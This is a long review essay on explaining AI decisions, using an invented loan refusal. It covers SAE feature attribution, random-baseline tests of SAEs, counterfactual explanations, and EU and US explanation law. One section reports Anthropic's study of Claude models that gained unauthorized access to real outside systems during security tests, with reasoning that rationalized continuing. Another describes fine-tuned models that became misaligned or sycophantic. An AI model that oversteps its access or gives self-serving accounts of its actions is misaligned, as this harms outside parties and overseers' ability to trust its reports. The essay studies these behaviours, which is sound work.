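1. Choose a prompt that the model sometimes answers badly and sometimes well, and sample one answer of each kind. Call the bad answer C and the good one C′.
2. Record the activation h_t at a middle layer for every token t of the prompt.
3. Estimate how much each feature's direction raised the probability of C, do the same for C′, and subtract.
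4. Average the differences over the tokens of the prompt and over many such pairs, and keep the 100 features with the largest values.
5. Steer a model with each of the 100, sample new answers, and have another language model grade them.

The estimate in step 3 uses the log-loss L of an answer, which is low when the model gives that answer a high probability. Write h̄ for the average activation over a large set of prompts. The effect of feature i at token t is the change in L when the activation's component along d_i goes from its actual value to the average one:

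ΔL = L(component set to h̄ · d_i) − L(component left at h_t · d_i)

If the loss of C goes up, the feature had been making C more likely. The SAEs in question typically have 2 million features, too many to ablate one by one, so Dupre la Tour and Mossing use a first-order (Taylor) approximation, as in the general attribution formula:

δ = −(g_t · d_i) × ((h_t − h̄) · d_i)

Here g_t is the gradient of L with respect to h_t. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the component along d_i is 5 at some token, 3 above its average of 2 elsewhere, and that raising it by one unit lowers the loss of the bad answer by 0.4 and raises the loss of the good answer by 0.1. Then δ is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for the bad answer and −0.1 × 3 = −0.3 for the good one, a difference of 1.5.

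The formula uses the component of the whole activation along d_i, whereas the earlier attribution formula used z_i, the strength that the SAE's encoder assigns to the feature. Directions overlap, so this component can be large even when z_i is zero. The method ranks the directions in a dictionary, and a high rank doesn't prove that the feature was active in the SAE.

This would be a problem for anyone citing the ranking as a reason, but it matters less for a list of leads, because step 5 doesn't depend on the estimate being accurate. Step 5 uses new answers and a grader that never sees the attributions. But it reuses the direction d_i, so it is less independent than a test that changes the input.

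#### What the tests found

Dupre la Tour and Mossing first studied a model that had been fine-tuned on inaccurate health information and had become misaligned on other subjects too. They collected 35 pairs of answers from it. Many of the top features had directions close to those the model uses to output words such as "outrage" (the top feature), "murdering" (the second) and "fraudulent" (the fourth). They collected 148 pairs from the second model, which sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have.

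They then steered the models with each feature, suppressing it in the misbehaving model to see whether the behaviour became rarer and strengthening it in a separate, well-behaved model to see whether the behaviour appeared. For comparison, they did the same with the 100 features whose activity differed most between the two models. In both case studies, more features from the attribution list than from the comparison set changed the behaviour, and the average change was larger. Many features on the attribution list also had effects outside the range that steering with random features typically produces.

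The same feature ranked first by attribution in both studies. It also had the strongest effect of all the features tested when used to steer towards bad behaviour, increasing misalignment by 53% in one study and undesirable validation by 40% in the other. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature. The texts that activate it most are long political arguments, and steering with it produces aggressive, incendiary writing.

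This is a good example of a useful lead. Few people would have guessed that bad health advice and excessive agreement with users were related, let alone that both were linked to political rants. Attribution identified the feature, and steering confirmed that it can produce both behaviours. But steering shows what the feature does when someone turns it up, which doesn't establish how much it contributed to any one of the 35 bad answers. The only evidence for that is the attribution estimate, which the steering was meant to check.

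#### From a tendency to one output

Dupre la Tour and Mossing average over pairs because quirks of wording in a single prompt affect the attributions, and averaging reduces this noise. They also subtract the good answer's attribution, which removes much of what the two answers have in common. Both steps make the result a better explanation of the behaviour, but averaging can make it a worse explanation of a single output.

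Suppose one feature has an attribution difference of 3.0 in 10 of the 35 pairs and zero in the other 25, for an average of about 0.86. Another feature has a difference of 0.8 in every pair, so it ranks lower. If an auditor picks one of the 35 bad answers at random and reports the top-ranked feature as the reason, the report will be wrong five times out of seven. A lender would make the same mistake if it worked out the main reasons for its refusals overall and sent them to every refused applicant.

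To remedy this, an auditor could use only the pair of answers for the decision in question and accept the noise, but this requires a prompt to which the model gives both answers. If the model refuses a particular applicant every time, there is no approval to sample. The auditor could write an approval, but Dupre la Tour and Mossing think attribution works best on answers the model has produced.

The method is also limited when both answers exist. The model processes the prompt before it writes anything, so the activations h_t are the same for C and C′, and only the gradients differ. The attribution difference can therefore help explain why the prompt made a bad answer likely, but not why the model gave the bad answer on one run and the good one on another, since that depended on the random sampling of words. An applicant who was refused but would have been approved on a second run should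 be told so before being told about any feature.

### How Anthropic weighed internal evidence about four incidents

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been wrongly told in their instructions that they had no internet access. Investigators wanted to know whether the models did this because they mistook the real systems for simulated ones.

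In July, Anthropic reported that this appeared to be the case, because the models repeatedly called the systems simulated in their written reasoning. It withdrew that claim in September. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards that conclusion despite considerable evidence against it, and that it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based only on the model's own statements. The new assessment examined three of the incidents in depth and added evidence from activations and experiments.

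Anthropic's main tools for reading activations were the natural language autoencoder (NLA) and the template lens, or T-lens. The NLA is a pair of language models that Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained to turn an activation into text and back. The T-lens scores how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a given word. Neither tool is an SAE, so the numbers below are not evidence about SAE features, but they do show how investigators with access to a model's activations decided how far to trust what they found.

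#### What the activations added

In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 explicitly referred to a simulation in its reasoning at 234 actions. At 44 of these (19%), the NLA's description indicated that the environment was real, although nothing in the surrounding text suggested this. The T-lens gave a weaker hint in the same direction. Words such as "perhaps" scored high at 11.6% of token positions in sentences describing the environment as simulated, compared with 8.2% in a matched control.

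Anthropic called these results inconclusive on their own and only weak evidence that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state. That seems right, since the NLA gave no such signal at the other 190 actions and NLAs sometimes produce made-up claims.

A description of an activation can also be accurate and still mislead. The investigators interrupted the transcript at many points to ask the model about its situation. In 103 of 2,430 answers that described its actions as harmless, NLA descriptions repeatedly mentioned rationalization, with phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". These phrases could mean that a wish to continue was shaping the answer, or they may only describe the text, since the model was writing an argument that its situation was simulated. A feature labelled "making excuses" would be ambiguous in the same way.

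In a second model, an internal research model, the investigators found the signal in 10 of 210 answers in which the model said it would not act against real targets and then carried on with the task. They found no reliable signal in the control answers, where it accepted that the targets were real and stopped. This makes it less likely that the NLA attaches the phrase to everything, though ten answers are not many.

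#### Tests that did not rely on activations

The investigators also ran experiments that did not change the activations. They showed each piece of evidence from the first incident to separate copies of Claude Mythos 5, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly drawn that conclusion at about 1% of actions. So the model could recognise the evidence, but something about the context had changed how the model interpreted it.

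The investigators also returned to specific points in the transcripts, edited the model's context and let it continue many times. Shortly before Claude Mythos 5 committed to a harmful plan, they added signs that the systems were real. The share of runs in which its reasoning mentioned that the systems might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went beyond its assigned environment in about 45% of runs, the same as before. If a mistaken belief in a simulation had been the main cause, the added signs should have lowered that rate.

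The belief did matter somewhat. An unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet made the model drop its original plan in every run, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. The sequence of earlier actions mattered too. A reminder of the task's limits stopped the model in 90% of runs when it came last in the context, but in only 40% when three turns of the model's own activity followed it. Anthropic suspects that this momentum from earlier actions contributed to the biased reasoning.

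The internal research model is a good test of how to explain a single action, because it stopped by itself. Its reasoning identified a real company, declared the company out of scope and ended the attack. Most people would say that it stopped because it realised the company was real. The investigators replayed the transcript from that point with various edits:

| Edit | Runs that stopped within ten actions |
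| --- | --- |
| None | 5.5% |
| Company name and other details made to look fictitious | 0% |
| Neutral sentence inserted into the reasoning | 14% |
| Sentence inserted: the environment is real | 100% |
| Sentence inserted: the environment is simulated | 0% |

The explanation that the model stopped because it recognised a real company is partly right. No run stopped when the company looked fictitious, so evidence of a real company seems to have been necessary. It was far from sufficient, since the model carried on in more than nine out of ten runs with the same evidence. The explanation therefore leaves out the role of chance. Neither the original reasoning nor a reading of the activations at that moment could have shown how large that role was, because measuring it takes repeated runs.

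Anthropic trusts written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them, even though both are reliable only if the model's account of why it acted is accurate and honest. It is less sure about activation readings and edited transcripts, which are sensitive to how researchers set them up. Edits can't reproduce the original environment exactly, and replays that start late in a transcript keep whatever the model had already done. Anthropic has more confidence in comparisons between conditions, such as the rows of the table, than in any single rate, because a language model did the grading and its errors partly cancel out in a comparison.

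### What this would mean for a refused loan

A lender could run tests like these far more easily than Anthropic could, because a loan application is short, the lender has the original file, and the output is a score. If "postcode area" appears among the leads, the auditor changes only the postcode and runs the model again. If the model now approves the application, the applicant can be told that the same application from another district would have succeeded, and this explanation doesn't depend on whether the feature dictionary is accurate.

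Such a test needs controls. An applicant with a score of 3.1 against a limit of 3.0 might get the loan after almost any edit, so the auditor should also try changes that shouldn't matter, such as listing the same entries in a different order. Random features served as the controls in OpenAI's study. Some leads are also hard to test by editing. A feature for "vague answers" may have been active across the whole application, and rewriting the application would change many other things.

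It is also unclear how much the features add. An auditor could change every field on a loan form in turn without looking at any activations, and the advice to start with simple methods suggests doing so. Features might help more with long free-text applications, which have too many possible edits to try them all. Dupre la Tour and Mossing's results are encouraging here, but they compared their list with other SAE features, not with the guesses of a person or another language model that had only read the 35 bad answers.

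## The view that current tests cannot tell learned features from random ones

Comparing features within one dictionary can show that a ranking identifies features worth investigating, but it can't show that the dictionary is better than one filled with random directions. Sceptics want to see a comparison with random directions first. They hold that an explanation is evidence only if the method would have failed to produce one when there was nothing to find. If a lender's software printed two plausible reasons even when a coin toss had decided the refusal, nobody should accept its reasons as evidence.

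*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose signal predicted the emotional situations. The analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some matched by chance. A dictionary with millions of features gives an analyst even more chances to find a match.

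### Readable features in random models

One way to check for this problem is to look for features in a model that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, replaced their weights with random numbers with the same mean and variance, and trained SAEs on the activations. For 100 features from each SAE, a language model wrote a label and then used it to judge which words in new texts activated the feature.

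In many settings, labels for the random models scored about as well as labels for the trained ones, especially in the larger models. But scores fell to about chance in a control where each word received new random numbers every time it occurred, so the scoring method can give low scores.

A random model processes the same word in a similar way each time, so an SAE can learn a feature for that word, and a label naming the word will be accurate. Heap and colleagues also measured how many different tokens activated each feature. In trained models, features responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, while in random models they mostly stayed tied to one or a few. Trained models therefore seem to have more abstract features, but the label scores don't reflect this. If an audit checked only whether "missed payment" was an accurate label, a feature that detects only those two words could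 pass.

### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomized the SAE instead. They began with synthetic data because a real model's true features are unknown. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the true features and built each activation by adding about 20 of them at varying strengths. They then trained four types of SAE, all with the correct dictionary size and sparsity: TopK, BatchTopK (which applies the TopK limit across a batch of inputs), JumpReLU (which learns a threshold for each feature) and Matryoshka (which nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones).

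In the more realistic version, some features were far more common than others. Each of the four types explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the true features and the other three recovered 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200 and still explained about 67% of the variance.

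A low reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary contains the right features. The bias towards common features could also hurt applicants with unusual circumstances. If very few files mention a frozen foreign bank account, the dictionary may have no feature for it, even if the model relies on that detail.

For real activations, from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, Korznikov and colleagues built three baselines:

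- **Frozen decoder:** every feature has a random direction that never changes. Training adjusts the encoder, so the SAE learns only when to activate each feature.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** directions start out random and can move a little. Each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, which allows an angle of about 37 degrees.
- **Frozen encoder:** the template that each feature matches against the activation is random and fixed. Training sets only the feature's threshold and its direction.

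If the standard tests measured learning, fully trained SAEs should have beaten these baselines easily, but the scores differed by at most 0.03. Interpretability was measured by how well a language model can predict a feature's activity from its label, and a baseline scored 0.87 and a trained SAE 0.90. Sparse probing tests how well the single best feature predicts a concept such as a person's profession. The baseline scored 0.69 and the trained SAE 0.72, where guessing scores 0.50. Causal editing copies feature strengths from one input to another, for example to make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about the language spoken there. The baseline scored 0.73 and the trained SAE 0.72.

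These pairs use the best baseline for each test. Results for BatchTopK at one layer of Gemma-2-2B show how much the baselines differ:

| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No baseline matches the trained SAE on everything. Korznikov and colleagues made 30 comparisons across three model layers, and trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 on variance explained, in 21 on probing and in 20 on editing. Each variant had only three training runs, so real differences could easily have gone undetected in the remaining comparisons. Still, the baselines come close enough to support the sceptical argument. On probing, random directions achieved almost nine-tenths of the trained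 SAE's advantage over guessing, so a good probing score is poor evidence that the directions mean anything.

### Whether the tests or the features are at fault

Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, and don't conclude that SAEs fail. One reason for caution is that each baseline still learns a good deal. If a random starting direction w and a true feature direction f are perpendicular unit vectors, the direction 0.8w + 0.6f is within the soft-frozen limit and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with f. A soft-frozen feature can therefore point partway towards any true feature, and its encoder can still learn to detect when that feature is present.

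But this can't be the whole explanation. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the required similarity to 0.95, which limits similarity with f to about 0.31, the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68.

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested an SAE with a random encoder and decoder, matched in sparsity to a trained SAE. The random SAE did worse on all six benchmarks he examined. For example, it scored 0.69 against 0.79 on labels, 0.74 against 0.86 on probing and 0.29 against 0.70 on editing. So the tests can detect when an SAE has learned nothing, although someone who saw only the probing score of 0.74 might take it for a weak but real result.

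Chanin also kept a trained encoder and shuffled the decoder, giving each feature another feature's direction. The label and probing scores did not change, while the editing score fell to 0.29. Attributing an individual decision to features requires both the feature strengths from the encoder and the directions from the decoder. With a shuffled decoder, a refusal letter could list "missed payment" with an accurate label but another feature's contribution, and neither the label score nor the probing score would reveal the mistake.

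Causal editing does depend on the directions, but it usually tests many features together. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) describes an editing procedure that controls which country the model assigns to a city. The procedure selected 2,828 features from a TopK dictionary of about 65,000, and 12,900 from a ReLU dictionary of the same size. Successfully editing thousands of features together provides little support for the two features named in a refusal letter.

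The editing score can also be hard to interpret. It averages success at changing the target fact and success at leaving other facts alone, so an edit with no effect would score about 0.5. At two of the three layers that Korznikov and colleagues studied, even fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51–0.53.

TopK led on synthetic data, including a separate benchmark with correlated features. But on real activations, frozen TopK baselines stayed competitive with trained TopK SAEs, and Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's advantage is an artefact of the simplified data. That conclusion seems too strong. If the standard tests can't detect learning reliably, a near tie on them doesn't show that TopK learned no more than its baselines.

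Better tests can separate learned features from random ones, at least in image models. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) made pairs of images that differ in one attribute, such as a bird whose belly is plain in one and striped in the other, and checked whether the features they had matched to stripes switched on. They also measured how well features match human annotations, and subtracted the score of an untrained SAE to correct for the advantage that a larger dictionary gets by chance. Only these two of the metrics they compared reliably distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones. Partly trained baselines like those of Korznikov and colleagues would be harder to distinguish from trained SAEs.

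A learned feature can still be unreliable in an individual case. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) rewrote texts without changing their meaning and checked which features stayed active. In their widest TopK SAE for GPT-2, common features stayed active about 96% of the time and rare ones about 59%. Two applicants who described the same unusual circumstance in different words might therefore receive different reasons for their decisions.

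### A null test for one refusal

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating an explanation as a statistical finding. The null hypothesis is that a system without the relevant mechanism would yield an equally good explanation. To test it, a researcher chooses a score T for the quality of an explanation, runs the whole method on B randomised versions of the system, and computes

p = (1 + number of randomised versions that score at least T) / (B + 1)

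With 20 randomised versions, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is just below the customary limit of 0.05.

Real findings can pass this test. In BERT, an older language model, probes for whether a film review was positive beat guessing at every layer, but they did not significantly beat probes on 100 randomised copies of the model at any layer. In a small Pythia model, probes for the location of places did beat probes on randomised copies in the final layers.

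For a refused loan, the lender should keep its model and the applicant's file as they are and randomise the dictionary, because the claim to test is that this dictionary explains this refusal. One possible version has four steps:

1. Before looking at any features, write down 20 edits to the application, such as deleting the missed payment or changing the postcode. Run the model on each edited version and record whether it still refuses.
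2. Produce the list of reasons as usual. Show it, with the original application, to a person or language model that has not seen the results, and ask for a prediction for each edit. T is the number of correct predictions.
3. Repeat step 2 with baseline dictionaries, including the selection of the largest contributions and the writing of labels.
4. Compute p.

Suppose the trained dictionary leads to 17 correct predictions, and 6 of 99 baselines do at least as well. Then p is 7/100, or 0.07, and the lender has not shown that its reasons are better than those from a partly random dictionary. Some edits should have results that common sense would predict wrongly, because otherwise the predictor could do well with any list of reasons, or with none.

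The baselines have to go through the full selection in step 3 because the trained dictionary also gets to choose its two reasons from hundreds of active features. Skipping this would repeat the mistake of the salmon study. The lender also shouldn't keep retraining its SAE until one passes, which is tempting because dictionaries vary between training runs. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that only 30% of features were shared across seeds in one case. *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies SAEs to neural networks that solve physics equations, took the useful precaution of storing a timestamped record of its predictions, thresholds and scoring rules before training the networks for the final test.

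The lender has to repeat the test for each file, because when Hoang and colleagues removed the same feature in many contexts, the effects on the output rarely had a consistent direction.

Even an explanation that passes may not be the only good one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a system whose output switches on if either of two internal parts is on, when the input always switches on both together. An explanation that names either part alone predicts the output perfectly, and preferring simpler explanations doesn't help to choose between them. Similarly, if a missed payment and a short employment history would each be enough for a refusal, deleting one at a time doesn't change the decision. The 20 edits should therefore include some that change several entries together.

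Computing time is a further limit. Each SAE that Korznikov and colleagues trained took about 12 hours on one graphics processor, so training 20 baselines for a small model would take about ten days, though the lender could reuse them for every applicant. But if the lender tested 1,000 refusals at the 0.05 limit, about 50 explanations could pass by chance even if none were good. A limit of 0.001 would reduce that to about one but require at least 999 baselines, or about 500 days of processor time.

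## The view that people need reasons they can contest, not a model's internals

If the lender's list of reasons passes such a test, the applicant has good evidence that features labelled "missed payment" and "postcode area" added 2.0 and 1.2 to the score. But they still don't know which entry in the file activated the first feature, whether that entry is correct, how to get the loan next time, or whether a lender may count a postcode against anyone. On the fourth view, an explanation owed to a person should answer questions like these, which a more accurate reading of the model's internals would not do.

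An explanation can serve one purpose without serving another. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, lists understanding a decision, contesting it, and recourse, which means knowing what to do to get a different result. Learning that a model counted age against them gives applicants grounds for a legal challenge but no recourse, because they can't change their age. Advice to cancel some credit cards offers recourse but no argument against the decision.

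By itself, a list of features serves all of these purposes poorly. An applicant can't interpret a contribution of 2.0 without knowing the scale and limit of the score. The applicant can change the application, but not a feature. A feature such as "postcode area" does at least give the applicant something to object to.

### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed an alternative in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017). A counterfactual explanation describes a small change in the input that would have changed the decision, such as "you would have got the loan if your income had been €4,000 higher". They wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it and get a better result in future. Producing a counterfactual explanation requires running the model on altered inputs but not looking inside it.

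Let x be the applicant's data, f(x) the model's score and y′ a score that would lead to approval. The method looks for altered data x′ that make the following sum as small as possible:

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term is large when the altered application misses the target score, and the second is large when it differs a lot from the original. Raising λ forces the search closer to the target. The distance d adds up the changes in all the entries k, each divided by how much that entry usually varies:

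d(x, x′) = Σ |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k

MAD_k is the median absolute deviation, the typical distance between an applicant's value and the median. Dividing by it makes euros and years comparable. If the typical deviation is €8,000 for income and two years for time in a job, an extra €4,000 counts as 0.5 and three extra years as 1.5. If either change alone would be enough for approval, the method reports the income change because it is smaller. Free text has no obvious measure of distance, so someone has to decide what counts as a small edit to a language model's input.

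The invented loan refusal shows how much depends on which counterfactual the lender reports. For simplicity, assume that changing an entry removes the matching feature's contribution and affects nothing else:

| Change to the application | Score | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.4 | Refuse |
| No missed payment | 2.4 | Approve |
| Different postcode | 3.2 | Refuse |
| Longer employment | 4.1 | Refuse |
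| Different postcode and longer employment | 2.9 | Approve |

Removing the missed payment is the only single change that leads to approval, so the lender could write "without the missed payment, you would have got the loan". That is true, and the applicant could contest it, but it conceals that the postcode counted. The lender could also truthfully add that a different postcode would not have changed the result, which would leave the applicant believing that the postcode was irrelevant. Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025), in *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*, call statements like the one about the postcode semi-factual.

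Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, which could include the last row of the table. This matters most to an applicant who did miss a payment and has no grounds to dispute it. But the lender still chooses which counterfactuals to send, and has little reason to choose the one most likely to lead to a complaint.

### Justification instead of explanation

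Górski goes further and argues that a description of how a model reached its output is the wrong thing to give a consumer. The argument uses a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, which is how someone arrives at a conclusion, and the context of justification, which is the case they make for it. In Górski's view, much of explainable AI describes only discovery. People expect a judge to justify a verdict with the facts, the relevant law and an argument connecting them to the verdict, not with a report of which neurons fired during the trial.

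A bank should therefore set out the facts of the case and the legal and contractual provisions it relied on, and explain how they led to the refusal. It also shouldn't offer an outside credit agency's assessment as its whole explanation, just as a judge can't offer an expert's opinion as the whole judgment. Górski calls purely technical explanations a "regulatory fiction", because a company can formally comply with the law while the consumer learns nothing useful.

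Prajescu and Confalonieri want explanations to be arguments that people can attack. In one format they describe, a past case becomes three rules: one favouring each side, and a third that decides which of those two prevails. For a loan, the rules might be that a missed payment counts against the applicant, that a payment missed through a bank's error does not, and that the second rule overrides the first. An applicant with proof of a bank error would then know to invoke the second rule.

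Some of Górski's evidence comes from studies in which lawyers were shown technical explanations. They were unsure how to interpret passages of text with the most influential parts marked, and tax lawyers found such explanations completely unlike the material they normally work with. These methods mark parts of the input and don't use SAE features. A feature label such as "missed payment" reads more like an ordinary reason than a highlighted word does, which may make it easier to understand but also makes it easier to mistake for a justification.

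The comparison with judges also has a weakness. A judge's stated reasons matter because a higher court can overturn a badly reasoned decision. A lender's reasons matter in a similar way only if the lender must reconsider when an applicant successfully contests them. Górski suggests that language models could write the justifications, concedes that these models sometimes invent facts, and proposes supporting them with logical rules based on expert knowledge. Without an effective check, such a system could write a persuasive justification for a refusal that the scoring model made on other grounds.

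### What the law requires

The European Union's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Article 22 allows them only if a contract requires them, the law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. Where the decision rests on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Górski reports that in an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice read "decision" broadly enough to include an outside agency's score if the lender draws strongly on it.

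Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The regulation mentions a right to an explanation only in recital 71, part of its introductory text, so lawyers disagreed for years about whether people had one. Some courts took a narrow view. An Amsterdam appeal court, for example, held that a company had to disclose only how its system weighs factors in general, not how it weighed them in the individual case.

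#### The ten-euro phone contract

The leading ruling on this right is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile operator refused a woman, identified as CK, a contract worth €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy in an automated assessment. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that showed very good credit standing, which contradicted the assessment behind the refusal.

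An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had broken Article 15(1)(h). The agency provided nothing more, yet the City of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling, and CK went to court again. The Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought CK should receive at least the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list scores calculated under the same rule during the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check this information.

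The Court of Justice of the European Union did not adopt this list. It held that people have a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, and a company must explain its system even if it is complex. The explanation must let people understand which of their data the company used. The Court suggested that the Vienna court could accept a statement of how far different data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation, although the Court did not call it that.

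The Court's reasoning supports much of the fourth view. It held that the main purpose of the right is to let people express their point of view and contest the decision. A long list of features and contributions would probably fail for the same reason as a formula. But the words "actually applied" rule out an incorrect explanation, even if it is clear and contestable. If the assessment behind the refusal differed from the score CK received, the agency has to explain how it reached that assessment.

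Dun & Bradstreet had argued that trade secrets protected it from disclosing more. Austrian law generally denied access to personal data if disclosure would compromise a trade secret, but the Court ruled that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion. A company that invokes trade secrets, or the privacy of other people in its data, must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see.

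#### The AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from certain high-risk AI systems, including credit scoring systems. The person affected can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanations must cover the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The article does not mention the model's internals.

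Whether people can use this right yet is open to argument. The Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026, but shortly beforehand the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main obligations for this group of high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on the wording alone it has applied since August 2026. A lender could reply that the rules defining a high-risk system are in the postponed part. It could also cite an amended transitional rule, which applies the Act to operators of high-risk systems already in use before the Chapter III date only if the design later changes significantly.

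Article 86 also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. Górski concludes that it doesn't cover consumer credit, because the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive has its own rule, which lets a refused consumer ask for a comprehensible explanation of the credit assessment, including the logic of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. National laws based on the directive were due to apply from 20 November 2026. The directive covers any assessment that involves automated processing of personal data, so a lender can't avoid it by having an employee approve each refusal.

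BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling should also guide the interpretation of Article 86. BEUC is the federation of Europe's national consumer organisations, so it has an interest in this dispute. It quotes the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, who argues that what an explanation must contain depends on a person's other rights. For example, people need to see errors to exercise a right to correct them, and the factors in a decision to exercise a right against discrimination. BEUC also wants companies to provide explanations without being asked.

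#### The United States

American credit law requires something closer to a list of reasons. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a refused applicant to the specific reasons, either with the refusal or on request. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, the lender must give the principal reasons and cannot simply cite its internal standards or a failure to reach the qualifying score. Under the official commentary, these reasons must be factors the lender actually considered, even if the applicant may not see how they relate to creditworthiness. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted.

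In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, told lenders that their duty to give specific reasons applies in full to complex algorithms, so a lender can't use its model's opacity as an excuse. That duty is in the statute and would remain even if the regulator withdrew its guidance.

A short list of labelled features could come close to meeting this duty if the labels were accurate, because a notice can consist of little more than the names of factors. The list would still depend on the lender's choice of baseline. Under the commentary, lenders can select the principal reasons in several ways, including by comparing the applicant with the average of all applicants or of those who only just passed. In the loan example, the choice of baseline determined whether the applicant was told about the postcode.

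### What legal experts made of credit explanations

In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked people who work on law and AI to judge explanations of decisions by an automated credit system. They analysed nine questionnaires and six interviews. The explanations included SHAP, which gives each input a positive or negative share of the model's prediction, and contrastive explanations, which present similar applications that would have had a different result.

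The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information, and State and colleagues could not conclude that any of the methods complied with the GDPR. The experts' views on whether an explanation complied were closely connected to how well it allowed people to exercise their rights, the standard the Court of Justice emphasised in the same year. State and colleagues also discuss the conflict of interest between the company providing an explanation and the person receiving it.

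The study had few participants, all selected for their expertise, so it can identify likely objections but not how widely lawyers share them. It also did not cover SAE features. Still, its results somewhat weaken the view that counterfactuals solve the problem, because the contrastive explanations, which are closely related, did not clearly pass either.

### Why a contestable reason also has to be true

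A reason can be easy to contest and still be false. CK could have challenged every detail of the score that Dun & Bradstreet sent her without learning why she could not get a phone contract.

A supporter of justification might answer that stated reasons should bind the lender whatever the model computed. If the lender cites a missed payment and the applicant proves it was a bank error, the lender has to approve the loan. This would protect applicants who can refute the stated reason, but not those for whom it is correct. A second applicant might have the same missed payment and postcode but a total score of 3.9. Without the missed payment the score would be 1.9, and without the postcode 2.7, so either change would lead to approval. If the lender cites only the missed payment and the applicant accepts that it is correct, nobody examines the postcode.

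Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, warns that people can hardly tell whether an opaque system discriminated against them. A system can discriminate without using ethnicity directly. In one example, an employer defines good workers as those who are rarely late. If people with an immigrant background are on average poorer and live further from work, this definition puts them at a disadvantage even when they do the job better. A postcode can also act as a stand-in for ethnicity, and a lender that wanted to hide this would prefer to give another reason.

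An auditor could test for this by changing the postcode and running the application again, but that can miss information that appears in more than one place. Suppose the first applicant's file also contains the address of a local employer, from which the model can infer the district. Changing the postcode might then lower the score only from 4.4 to 4.2, while removing the "postcode area" feature would lower it to 3.2. An auditor who relied on the first test would conclude that the district hardly mattered, but noticing that the feature stayed active would give them a reason to change the employer's address as well and run the model again.

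The applicant doesn't need to see any of this. Under the procedure in *Dun & Bradstreet*, a data protection authority or court can examine material that the company wants to keep secret. The GDPR also lets data protection authorities demand all the information they need for their work. The authority or court could also use the technical documentation that Annex IV of the AI Act requires, although a court would apply its own standards for expert evidence.

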